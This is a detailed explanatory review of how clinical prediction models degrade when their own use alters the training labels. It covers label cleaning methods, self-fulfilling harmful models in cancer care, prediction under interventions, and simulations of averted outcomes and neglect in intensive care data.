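An algorithm called LRE reweights records instead of removing them outright. At each training step, it gives more weight to records whose updates would also reduce the model's error on a validation set, and no weight to records whose updates would increase it. LRE came second on the intensive care data. However, the validation set must be clean, which for a deployed model means using records from before deployment or from patients whose care the model did not influence. LRE also did worse than doing nothing when there was no contamination, because it slowed learning from new data, so a hospital would need to know that its records were contaminated before using it.

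Hausman rescaling, which came third, leaves all the records in and changes what the model has to match. Hausman and colleagues devised it for measurement errors such as dishonest answers in surveys. If a share α of true survivors ends up in the record as deaths, then a patient with a true risk of *f* has a recorded risk of

α + (1 − α)*f*.

With α = 0.2, a true risk of 10% becomes a recorded risk of 28%, the same as the mortality in the example's new records. Training compares this rescaled figure with the label, so the model can account for the extra deaths without raising its estimate *f*. The method needs little extra computation and can be combined with the others. Adam and colleagues recommend it wherever error amplification is a risk, although it helped less on the income data. Its weakness is that it uses the same α for everyone, whereas in the simulation every survivor above the threshold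 got a false label and no survivor below it did.

### Why these labels are harder to find than random errors

To test whether the valuation methods could find false labels, the researchers made two versions of the income and credit datasets, changing negative labels to positive at random in one and only where the model had wrongly flagged them in the other. On the income data, leave-one-out valuation, Data Shapley and low-confidence dropping all found the random errors more often than chance would. They had more trouble with the model's own errors, on which low-confidence dropping did best. On the credit data, which is harder to predict, none of them found the model's errors better than chance. The intensive care data was too large for this experiment, so the researchers did not directly measure how well these methods find false labels in medical records.

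The difference makes sense because a random error will sometimes record a death for a young patient with normal blood tests, which contradicts thousands of similar records. Error amplification instead mislabels the survivors who look most like patients who die, because those are the ones the model flags. These false labels fit the pattern the model has already learned, and removing any one of them barely changes the model's errors. With each update, the false labels become a larger part of the pattern that a cleaning method has to compare them with.

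Statisticians call errors that depend on the patient's characteristics instance-dependent label noise, and some later work uses outside evidence to address it. *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2023) describes a method that learns how errors relate to characteristics from a small set of records with known true labels, then applies that relation to the full dataset. The method did better than existing ones on several datasets, but its success depended partly on how representative the small set was, and the tests used artificially added errors.

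Experts could create such a set for a diagnosis by reviewing charts or scans, but not for the palliative care scenario, because no review can establish whether a patient who died would have lived with treatment. Asking the doctors afterwards does not solve this, since they have already seen the prediction. Adam and colleagues, who point this out, suggest recording doctors' opinions before and immediately after they see the prediction, for a random fraction of patients, and excluding the kinds of records for which the model's predictions prove unreliable. This would interrupt work on the ward, so they propose it only for a fraction of patients, but it would provide much better evidence than any of the statistical methods.

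### How realistic the simulations are

Adam and colleagues call their work a worst-case analysis. Except in the comparison with partial adoption, the 2022 experiments also assume that every false alarm becomes a label. That assumption is extreme for deaths in intensive care. In the example, mortality among new patients rises from 10% to 28%, an increase any hospital would notice without a *t*-test.

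The threshold does not fit the scenario either. Of the 5,000 flagged patients, only 1,400, or 28%, would have died with full treatment. Doctors seem unlikely to withdraw care from patients with a 72% chance of survival, even if they trust the model. A false positive rate of 20% is more plausible for an alert that prompts a closer look. For withdrawing care, a hospital would presumably use a far stricter threshold, closer to the last row of the earlier table, where 8% of the deaths in the new data are of patients who would have survived with full treatment. That would still be 180 avoidable deaths, but the next model would deteriorate much more slowly. The high contamination rates are more plausible for copied diagnoses, where a doctor who accepts a false alarm adds a line to a report and the label changes without a patient dying.

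The partial-adoption runs are closer to practice, but in them clinicians reject false alarms at random, whereas real clinicians would tend to reject the ones that look wrong. The remaining false labels would then be fewer, but they would be the most plausible ones and even harder for a cleaning method to find.

The results also vary with the data. On artificial data with ten predictors and a simple underlying rule, Adam and colleagues found that the model got worse at first and then recovered, because it eventually received enough correct labels to outweigh the false ones. They treat this as a special case of an easy problem. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov later derived conditions for two extremes of repeated learning in general in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024). In one, the gap between predictions and recorded outcomes shrinks to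 nothing, and in the other, which they identify with error amplification, it spreads out without limit. Their experiments used only synthetic data, so they do not settle which outcome to expect in a hospital. The Toronto simulations could look like either, because as the labels come to copy the model, its errors shrink when measured against the recorded outcomes but grow when measured against the true ones.

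The assumption that only false positives change labels is the hardest to defend. It holds if clinicians respond to a prediction of death only by stopping treatment, but it leaves out averted outcomes, as in the sepsis case that Balcarcel and colleagues describe. If treatment saved a quarter of the 1,400 correctly flagged patients in the example, 350 deaths would be recorded as survivals. In 2022 Adam and colleagues acknowledged this danger for deployed models but excluded it from their definition as a different phenomenon that needs different methods. They also say that corresponding results would hold if false negatives changed labels instead, as when a reader copies a false all-clear, but they never simulate both kinds of error changing labels together.

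## A cancer survival model that stays accurate while it harms patients

In the Toronto simulations, the damage starts with false alarms, but a model can also harm patients when its predictions are correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a hospital uses a model to withhold a treatment that works, the model may still rank patients as well as before, or better. The paper contains proofs and calculations on invented populations, and it covers a single deployment without retraining.

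### The radiotherapy example

A cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest expected survival, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers use the centre's past records to fit a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients who have them, and the centre stops treating those patients.

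But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. In the example, the centre has withdrawn it from patients with fast-growing tumours, who now die sooner, and still gives it to patients with slow-growing tumours, whose survival it doesn't improve. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, which makes the model better at telling them apart.

The case is hypothetical, but doctors do ration treatment in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. It is less clear how often doctors use AI models for this purpose. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ian Simpson of the University of Edinburgh said that the NHS did not yet use AI outcome-prediction models very widely.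 He also thought the problem was less serious for diagnostic tools, because clinicians would probably still decide on treatment through existing processes.

### What "harmful" and "self-fulfilling" mean

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call the combination of a model and its threshold self-fulfilling if the model's AUC is at least as high after deployment as before.

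This use of "self-fulfilling" is unusual. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a single prediction self-fulfilling when people find it credible and act on it, and their action brings about the predicted outcome. Under the AUC definition, a model that changes nothing is self-fulfilling, and so is one that helps patients while keeping its AUC. Calling a model self-fulfilling is therefore a criticism only if the model is also harmful. A self-fulfilling model's predictions can also be correct, whereas a self-confirming error requires a wrong prediction. The cancer model's survival estimates were accurate for patients who received radiotherapy.

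### An example with numbers

Suppose the centre sees 1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours and 1,000 with slow-growing ones. In the fast-growing group, 40% survive a year with radiotherapy and 20% without it. In the slow-growing group, 70% survive either way. The centre has always given everyone radiotherapy, so its model predicts 40% survival for the first group and 70% for the second. The centre now withholds radiotherapy from anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%.

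Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the appendix to their 2023 preprint that when a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the share of deaths that occurred in the fast-growing group.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment withheld below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
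| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 700 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 700 / 1,100 = 64% | 700 / 900 = 78% |
| Specificity | 600 / 900 = 67% | 800 / 1,100 = 73% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The rule causes 200 additional deaths within the year and raises the AUC by 0.10. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was performing better than expected.

### When a higher AUC means harm

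The proof assumes that the treatment, the outcome and the feature the model uses are all binary. It also assumes that the hospital treated everyone or no one before deployment, that it treats only the group scoring above the threshold afterwards, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, the AUC cannot fall if treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, and it must fall if treatment lowers that chance in both.

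This happens because only one group's treatment changes. If that group's outcomes move away from the other group's, the model separates the two more easily. Whether this is good or bad for patients depends on which group's outcomes changed and in which direction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list all the combinations.

| What the model predicts, and whom the hospital then treats | Policy before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
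|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; treats patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival; treats patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad event; treats patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad event; treats patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the top row. In the bottom row, a falling AUC reflects averted outcomes.

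The conditions for harm do not depend on the model's accuracy on past records, so a high AUC in external validation (a test on patients from elsewhere) does not guarantee that using the model will help anyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues varied the size of the treatment effect in a numerical experiment and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. The harm does not require an unusual treatment, since some harmful, self-fulfilling cases occurred even when the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, was the same in both groups.

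The table is harder to use in a real hospital, where doctors have usually treated some patients and not others before the hospital adopted the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with models that use continuous features. They offer the table only as a way to check whether a model may have done harm after a hospital has deployed it without a proper evaluation.

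### Why stable calibration does not prove benefit

A calibration check would have caught the problem at the cancer centre, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the paper's other main result is a reason not to treat continued calibration as evidence that a model benefits patients or is safe to keep.

Suppose a model is calibrated on historical records and leads the hospital to treat one group and not the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that it stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment policy did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. This is because, if predicted survival matches actual survival both before and after deployment, and the predictions are the same, then actual survival is the same too, so the model has not improved the outcome it predicts.

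The proof assumes that each score belongs to only one kind of patient. In a model with dozens of predictors, many kinds of patient have the same score, and a new policy could save some and harm others without changing their average outcome. Stable calibration in such a model could therefore hide harm as well as a lack of benefit.

### What the retrained model learns

The usual response to the failed calibration check would be to retrain. If the centre refits its model to the records made under the new rule, the model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and 70% for slow-growing ones. These match the records exactly, and the AUC is 0.75. Since 20% is still below the threshold, the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy, and the next year's records match as well. The retrained model is calibrated both before and after deployment because the harmful change in treatment came with the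 previous model, and retraining makes that change permanent.

Retraining also makes the decision harder to reverse. The original prediction of 40% was close to the threshold, so a centre that relaxed its rule to 35% would have started treating these patients again. The retrained model's prediction is below 35%, so they would remain untreated even under the relaxed rule.

Of the 800 deaths now on record in the fast-growing group, 200 are contaminated labels, assuming radiotherapy would not have shortened anyone's life. As in the palliative care scenario, chart review cannot identify them. Keeping the old records helps only a little. If the centre trains on equal numbers of old and new records and ignores treatment, the model predicts 30% survival, which is wrong whether or not a patient gets radiotherapy.

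*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the example, this would move the prediction back towards 40%, but the centre would still withhold treatment at that figure. Cleaner labels cannot fix a rule that selects patients by how long they are expected to live, when it should select them by whether the treatment would help them.

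### Prediction under interventions

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models built for treatment decisions, including prediction under interventions. An ordinary model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome *Y* among past patients with characteristics *X* under the care they received. Prediction under interventions estimates E[*Y*(*a*) | *X*], the average outcome patients with those characteristics would have if clinicians gave them treatment *a*, so the clinician gets one estimate for each treatment option.

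| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 0 |

With these estimates, the centre would treat the fast-growing group and stop treating the other. It would give half as much radiotherapy as before, and the number of survivors would stay at 1,100. The original model's AUC and calibration would not change, because survival in each group would stay the same. Under the calibration result, this model would count as useless for treatment decisions, even though 1,000 patients would avoid the side effects. "Useless" is too strong, because the result covers only the outcome that the model predicts, and patients also care about other outcomes.

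Such estimates require records of who received the treatment, when it started and stopped, and what influenced doctors' choices. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) lists the standard assumptions. Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the one that the treatment they received would produce. Overlap, or positivity, means that every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment. No unmeasured confounding means that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

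Confounding can be large even in a simple case. Suppose half the patients with fast-growing tumours are fit and half are frail. Radiotherapy raises one-year survival from 35% to 55% for the fit and from 5% to 25% for the frail, a gain of 20 points for both. If doctors treat 80% of the fit patients and 20% of the frail ones, then 49% of treated patients and 11% of untreated patients survive, an apparent gain of 38 points.

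Inverse probability weighting, one of the techniques that Balcarcel and colleagues list for these models, can correct this. It weights each patient by the inverse of their chance of getting the treatment they got. A treated frail patient had a 20% chance of treatment and counts as five people, while a treated fit patient counts as 1.25. With these weights, survival comes out at the correct 40% with treatment and 20% without. But researchers can calculate the weights only if somebody recorded how fit the patients were. If doctors judged fitness by eye and never wrote it down, the estimate stays at 38 points, and researchers can't tell from the data that it is wrong.

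Randomised trials avoid the problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues caution that trials are often small and have strict entry criteria, so their results may not apply to the patients a hospital sees. Trials of long-term treatment also need causal methods if participants stop treatment or drop out. Some researchers combine trial data with routine records to cover a wider population.

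### Where prediction under interventions fails

The overlap assumption is a particular problem for a deployed model because a strict threshold rule destroys overlap. After the cancer centre adopts its rule, every patient with a slow-growing tumour gets radiotherapy and no patient with a fast-growing one does. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* calls prediction in such a case "pure extrapolation". If nothing else changed, the centre could compare its old and new records and find that radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% in the fast-growing group. But it has never left a slow-growing tumour untreated. If its model used the same odds ratio for both groups, it would predict that survival in the slow-growing group falls to about 47% without treatment, when the true figure is 70%.

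There was no overlap before deployment either, because the centre gave everyone radiotherapy. Its records could not have included outcomes without radiotherapy, so the remedy needs data from elsewhere even in the setting of the proofs. Doctors who override the rule would provide some, but they would probably override it for their fitter patients, which would bring back the confounding.

Many developers train only on patients who received the treatment, but this does not solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes for patients on ECMO. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to inform decisions about starting it in new patients.

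Clinicians face further difficulties when they use a model repeatedly on the same patient. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who starts blood pressure medication and whose systolic pressure falls from 140 to 130. At the next visit, a model that includes both the medication and the pressure counts the benefit twice, once for the drug and once for the lower reading. One of the paper's solutions is to keep using the untreated value of 140.

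They applied their models to the records of 4 million people in the UK, fixing the effects of treatments and risk factors at causal values instead of fitting them freely. If those values come from trials, this should protect them during retraining, because contaminated labels cannot alter a number that the developers do not refit. Fixing the effects made the version that handles several interventions less well calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and observed risk of 0.5 percentage points. Adding a separate, conventionally fitted baseline model reduced the gap to 0.1 points. The approach also requires the researchers to know which risk factors each treatment acts on, and to assume that two treatments with the same effect on blood pressure prevent the same amount of disease through that effect.

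Each record shows the outcome of only one course of care, so good calibration against the records cannot confirm the estimates for treatments that patients did not get. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard the cluster randomised trial as the best test, both for ordinary models used in treatment decisions and for prediction under interventions. In such a trial, randomly chosen clinicians get the model, the others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. At the cancer centre, 45% of patients would survive the year in the group with the original model and 55% in the group without it, so a trial would reveal the harm regardless of the AUC. Balcarcel and colleagues also call randomised trials the gold standard, but note that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may need recalibrating and testing again.

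## Simulated hospital use in which alerts prevent the predicted outcome

The cancer centre used its model to withhold treatment, but hospital alerts usually prompt extra care. That care may prevent the predicted outcome, and the patient's record then shows that it didn't occur. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated the effect of training models on such records. Most of the contamination in this simulation is supposed to come from correct warnings, whereas in the Toronto simulations only false alarms could change a label.

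The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, published the peer-reviewed version in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. They used about 130,000 critical care admissions from five Mount Sinai facilities and MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that Adam and colleagues also used. A program changed the labels according to rules the researchers chose, and no clinician saw a prediction.

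ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the published results. A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% when developers built it after the hospital had been using a kidney injury model. Two models used at the same time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These are relative losses, so a fall in specificity from 0.50 to 0.40 is a 20% loss.

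### How often a warning changes the record

Vaid and colleagues use two rates to describe a model's influence. The intervention rate is the share of correct warnings that lead clinicians to change a patient's care, whether or not the change helps. The effective intervention rate, as in the earlier sepsis example, counts only the warnings where that change prevents the outcome. If clinicians act on half of the correct warnings, and the change in care prevents the outcome for one in ten of those patients, the intervention rate is 50% and the effective intervention rate is 5%.

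The researchers ran the simulation at rates of 0, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%, and compared the other results with those at 0, which represents a model that nobody uses. These rates are assumptions. To find the rate on a real ward, researchers have to study a system in use, such as the warning system CHARTwatch.

Even a low effective intervention rate can sound as if it changes more outcomes than it does. A model with 90% sensitivity correctly flags 900 of every 1,000 patients who would die. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, the program changes 45 of those deaths to survivals and leaves the other 955 in the record.

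### Retraining a mortality model

For the retraining scenario, Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten periods of equal length. They trained a model on one period and simulated its use in the next, where the program changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals. They then retrained and recalibrated the model, reset its threshold to give 90% sensitivity, and moved on to the next period without correcting the changed labels. The model used demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results from a 12-hour window.

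The preprint's main result comes from the lowest rate, 5%, after a single retraining.

| Measure | Model not in use | Effective intervention rate of 5% | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.74 | 9.5% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.38 | 0.32 | 15.8% |
| Specificity at 90% sensitivity | 0.44 | 0.27 | 38.6% |

The area under the precision-recall curve summarises what share of flagged patients have the outcome, across all thresholds. With the fall in specificity, the model would wrongly flag 730 of every 1,000 survivors instead of 560. Clinicians would probably ignore many alerts from either version.

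The published paper, quoted in HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, gives the same explanation as Lenert and colleagues, that successful treatment breaks the link between predictors and outcome. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as expected if this explanation is correct.

The much-quoted 39% loss of specificity after one retraining is larger than the typical loss and comes from an early period in which even the unused model did badly. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 0.60 for the unused model, 0.48 at a rate of 5% (a relative loss of 20%) and 0.41 at a rate of 50% (a relative loss of 31%). Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings. Shuffling the patients' admission dates made little difference, so changes in the patient population over the years do not explain the decline.

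Retraining can also help. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a study of emergency triage, retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893 on records from 2018 to 2023. The predictions apparently did not affect the labels in that simulation, so retraining added newer data without contamination. The gain of 0.018 is less than a quarter of the drop in AUC that Vaid and colleagues report after one retraining at the lowest rate.

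In an accompanying editorial, *When Clinical Prediction Is Steering the Ship*, Robinson, Garibaldi and Lindquist (2023) compared the decline with the collapse of large language models trained repeatedly on their own output, according to ACP Internist. The comparison better fits labels copied from a model's output. When treatment averts an outcome, the record of what happened to the patient is accurate, but the next model goes wrong because it doesn't account for the treatment.

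### Deaths from neglect

The program also changes some survivals to deaths, because Vaid and colleagues reasoned that clinicians who trust a model may neglect patients it scores as low risk. In the retraining scenario, they relabeled as deaths 1% of the patients who the model correctly predicted would survive, at every effective intervention rate. The results above include these deaths.

One per cent matters because it applies to a large group. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die, and a model with an AUC of 0.82 flags 900 of them. If the scores of survivors and non-survivors follow bell curves of equal width, the model has a specificity of 0.505 and correctly clears about 4,550 survivors. Neglect then adds about 45 deaths and treatment, at the lowest rate, prevents 45, so the simulated model has no net effect on deaths. If only 5% of patients would die without the model, it prevents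 about 22 deaths and causes about 48.

Neglect also does more damage per label, because the deaths it adds are all below the threshold, whereas the averted deaths were all above it. With 45 averted deaths removed, the model still catches 855 of the 955 recorded deaths, or 89.5%, and the developers can get back to 90% by lowering the threshold slightly. If the neglect deaths are the only change, the model catches 900 of 1,045 deaths, or 86%, and the developers have to lower the threshold a long way to restore 90%, which flags many more survivors.

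The following table shows the specificity in this example after the developers reset the threshold. The figures are not from the preprint and are based on the assumption that retraining does not change the ranking of patients.

| Labels changed by | Effective intervention rate of 5% | Effective intervention rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Averted outcomes only | 0.495 | 0.381 |
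| Neglect only | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| Both | 0.408 | 0.294 |

At the lowest rate, averted outcomes alone lower specificity by 0.01, about a tenth of the combined loss. At a rate of 50%, they lower it more than neglect does. If 5% of patients would die instead of 10%, neglect alone lowers specificity to 0.34, while the effect of averted outcomes stays the same.

The preprint's figures fit this explanation. Raising the effective intervention rate from 5% to 50% averts ten times as many deaths for the same model, but the average loss of specificity grew only from 0.12 to 0.19. If averted outcomes were the whole cause, the loss should have grown roughly tenfold. A straight line through the two results gives a loss of about 0.11 at a rate close to zero, as a fixed amount of neglect would produce. Vaid and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss as directly proportional to the use and usefulness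 of the model.

The published range raises the same doubt. Its upper end, 39%, matches the preprint's result for the lowest rate, so if the range covers all the rates, no higher rate did more damage after one retraining.

In the example with 10% mortality, neglect explains only part of the fall in AUC to 0.74. Adding the neglect deaths to the test labels would lower the measured AUC of an unchanged model from 0.82 to just under 0.80, and averted outcomes at the lowest rate would hardly change it. A larger fall would require a higher share of neglect deaths or a real loss of ranking ability. Each retraining also used only part of the data, which makes the results less stable.

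Vaid and colleagues describe an effective intervention rate of 0 as laboratory conditions, in which the model has no effect on patients, so the baseline presumably contains no neglect deaths. But they also applied the 1% rule independently of that rate, so they may have applied it to the baseline too. In that case, the comparison isolates the effect of averted outcomes, and it is hard to explain why so few of them did so much harm.

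Vaid and colleagues criticised the Toronto simulations for assuming unrealistic levels of neglect, and argued that retraining impairs a model "with no or minimal consideration of neglect". Their main text gives no separate figures for runs without neglect. A 1% death rate from neglect is itself a strong assumption in intensive care, where staff monitor every patient closely, so the result at the lowest rate is weak evidence that a few averted outcomes can ruin a model. The evidence of serious damage at rates around 50% is much stronger, because neglect cannot explain the additional loss there.

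### Marking or excluding treated patients

The researchers tried to repair the training data in two ways, by adding a feature that recorded whether clinicians had acted on a prediction for each patient and by excluding the patients for whom they had. Both methods improved performance. In the retraining scenario, they mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve but not specificity. The preprint's main text does not include separate figures for the two methods.

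Neglect would explain this pattern too. Both methods identify patients by a warning that somebody acted on, so they miss the neglected patients, who never had a warning. Those patients' deaths stay in the data after the repair. Neglect adds deaths among patients with low scores, and specificity at 90% sensitivity depends heavily on those deaths. The area under the precision-recall curve depends more on patients with high scores, the group in which outcomes were averted.

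Vaid and colleagues found that models trained with the mark as a feature relied on it too heavily and did worse on later patients. Suppose only patients saved by treatment are marked. All the marked patients survive, so the model learns to predict survival from the mark. But a new patient has no mark when the model first scores them, because nobody has acted on the prediction yet.

The mark would be more useful if it also covered patients who died despite the extra care. A model could then estimate risk with and without a response to the warning, which is close to prediction under interventions. It would still need causal methods, since clinicians may respond to the warnings that look most serious. Van Geloven and colleagues also want developers to state which treatment conditions a model's predictions assume. For a retrained warning system, that would mean stating whether a risk of 10% assumes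 that clinicians respond to the warning.

Excluding the patients for whom clinicians acted on a warning removes the averted outcomes, but it also removes the patients who died anyway. When the clinicians' actions are rarely effective, this exclusion can do more harm than the contaminated labels. Suppose, in the example above, that clinicians act on 450 of the 900 correct warnings and save 45 patients. Excluding all 450 leaves 450 flagged deaths and the 100 deaths that the model missed. The missed deaths are now a much larger share of the total, so the developers have to lower the threshold until specificity is 0.381. With the contaminated labels, specificity would have been 0.495, ignoring neglect.

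If clinicians acted on a random half of the warnings, the developers could fix this with weighting, by counting each of the other flagged patients twice. In practice, clinicians do not choose at random, so the developers would have to know what influenced their choices. Estimating the effect of radiotherapy poses the same difficulty.

Vaid and colleagues warn that excluding patients makes deaths rarer in the training data, which makes the model harder to train. Their experiments removed patients in proportion to the intervention rate, which a hospital can do only if it knows which patients' care changed because of a prediction. Otherwise, it might have to exclude every patient with a positive prediction, as in the method that did best in the Toronto simulations.

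Under the same conditions, XGBoost did better than LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. But XGBoost is harder for clinicians to interpret, which could make them less willing to use it.

Most of the proposed repairs require a record of which predictions clinicians acted on, and the researchers recommend that hospitals start keeping one immediately. They think hospitals would have to stop using existing models until better systems for delivering predictions were in place. Recording clicks on an "accept" button would not be enough, since a doctor may accept an alert without changing the patient's care, or may already have decided to treat the patient. ACP Internist reports that the paper also advises developers to simulate a model's updating strategy at each site before deploying it there. Developers should simulate averted outcomes and neglect separately to tell which is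 causing the damage.

### How a kidney injury model affects a later mortality model

One model's alerts can also contaminate the labels used to train a model that predicts something else. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death. Clinicians who respond to its alerts prevent some of the injuries and some of the deaths that would have followed. A different team then trains a mortality model on the same records, perhaps without knowing that the kidney model exists.

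Vaid and colleagues simulated this with the Mount Sinai data. They treated a death as linked to kidney injury if it came within 72 hours of the injury. The mortality model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked. At a sensitivity of 90% and an effective intervention rate of 5%, the kidney model should avert 404 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 18 deaths, which is the number they report.

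| | Kidney model not in use | Effective intervention rate of 5% | Effective intervention rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked deaths averted | 0 | 18 | 185 |
| Specificity of the mortality model | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The AUC fell by at most 4%, from 0.86 to 0.83, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would see little of the damage. The same was true in the Toronto simulations of logistic regression.

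Neglect is a much smaller problem in this scenario, because the program adds deaths only among patients whose kidney injury the model missed, and only for 1% of them. The scenario is therefore a better test of the effect of averted outcomes. But the loss of specificity is still strangely out of proportion to the number of deaths averted. Specificity fell by 0.05 when 18 deaths were averted, fewer than 2% of the total, and by only 0.09 when 185 were averted.

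Chance may be part of the reason. The threshold for 90% sensitivity depends on the lowest-scoring tenth of the deaths, about 107 patients here. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a sample of about 1,000 deaths estimates specificity only to within about 0.04, and the loss at the lowest rate is close to that margin. The comparison may be more precise than that if the same patients appear in every run, but a confidence interval around the difference would be more informative than the percentages.

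The fall in the area under the precision-recall curve is also difficult to interpret, because this measure tends to fall when the outcome becomes rarer, even if the model ranks patients equally well. At a rate of 50%, the kidney model averts 17% of the deaths. If the researchers tested the mortality model on labels that counted patients whose deaths were averted as survivors, some of the fall occurred because deaths were rarer.

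The scenario also assumes that preventing the kidney injury prevents the death that followed it, which would often be wrong. For example, septic shock may cause a patient to lose kidney function and die two days later, and protecting the kidneys would not necessarily save the patient. The simulation therefore probably overstates how many deaths a kidney model would avert at a given rate.

Retrained models in the first scenario underestimated risk, but the mortality model in this scenario overestimated it compared with the baseline. Averted deaths in the training data should lower predicted risks, so the result is unexpected if the test labels were clean. Vaid and colleagues do not explain the difference. Marking or excluding the affected patients helped to varying degrees at low rates but made no noticeable difference at high rates.

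Even if each model averts only a few deaths, the effects can add up. Death can follow kidney injury, sepsis or pneumonia, and a hospital may have a warning system for each. Three models that each averted 18 different deaths would together change about 5% of the death labels in this dataset. A model that predicts death can also affect the labels for kidney injury, since closer monitoring of patients at high risk of death may prevent kidney injuries. The researchers expect the same problem when the links between outcomes are less obvious, and think it will be worse when those links extend over longer periods.

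The researchers conclude that any model that influences a patient's care may permanently taint that patient's data. *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Mount Sinai's summary of the study, warns that such data may be inappropriate for training further models. Taken literally, this would rule out most new records at a hospital with several models in use. At the low rates in the simulation, fewer than 2% of the deaths changed, so it seems better to record the treatment and test how much it matters than to discard the patient's data.

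The researchers also argue that label inversion cannot affect diagnostic models, because treatment cannot change a diagnosis that has already been made. This is true for averted outcomes, but diagnostic models are still vulnerable to copied labels. The researchers note that a diagnostic model can also damage the data for later prognostic models if it moves the sickest patients to the front of the queue, because those patients then get faster care and severe disease appears less dangerous in the records.

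### Several models in use at once

The remaining scenario involves no retraining. A kidney injury model and a mortality model score the same patient from the same blood tests and vital signs. A doctor responds to one prediction by giving fluids, which change the patient's condition. The other prediction still reflects the patient's condition before the treatment.

Vaid and colleagues simulated hospital use by having clinicians act on predictions in random order. Once clinicians had acted on one prediction for a patient, the program treated that patient's other predictions as invalid. This invalidation depends on the intervention rate, since treatment can change blood results without preventing the outcome. Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that are still valid and correct. In the main runs, the researchers also added a dummy third model and let clinicians act on false alarms.

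| | Kidney injury model | Mortality model |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid predictions at an intervention rate of 10% | 118 | 141 |
| Invalid predictions at an intervention rate of 75% | 5,841 | 6,962 |
| Effective accuracy with no intervention | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Effective accuracy at an intervention rate of 75% | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The starting accuracies are below 0.5 because the threshold gives 90% sensitivity but also flags a large share of patients without the outcome. For a rare outcome, a program that predicted "no event" for everyone would have a much higher accuracy but no clinical use.

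The number of invalid predictions looks as if it grows with the square of the intervention rate, not exponentially as the researchers describe. Between the two rows, the intervention rate rises 7.5-fold and the number of invalid predictions rises about 50-fold, which is close to the square of 7.5 (56). That would make sense if a prediction counted as invalid only when clinicians would have acted on both it and another prediction for the same patient. Two points are too few to determine the shape of the curve, but either way there is little interference when clinicians seldom act.

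The loss of effective accuracy follows almost directly from its definition. If each model made 23,053 predictions, the reported total, then at the 75% rate, 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the mortality predictions were invalid. Effective accuracy fell by similar amounts, 25% and 28%. The simulation therefore measures how often predictions would clash under its rules and provides no independent evidence of how much a treatment changes another model's score. In practice, a mortality alert that leads a nurse to check a patient more often may not make the kidney prediction any less accurate.

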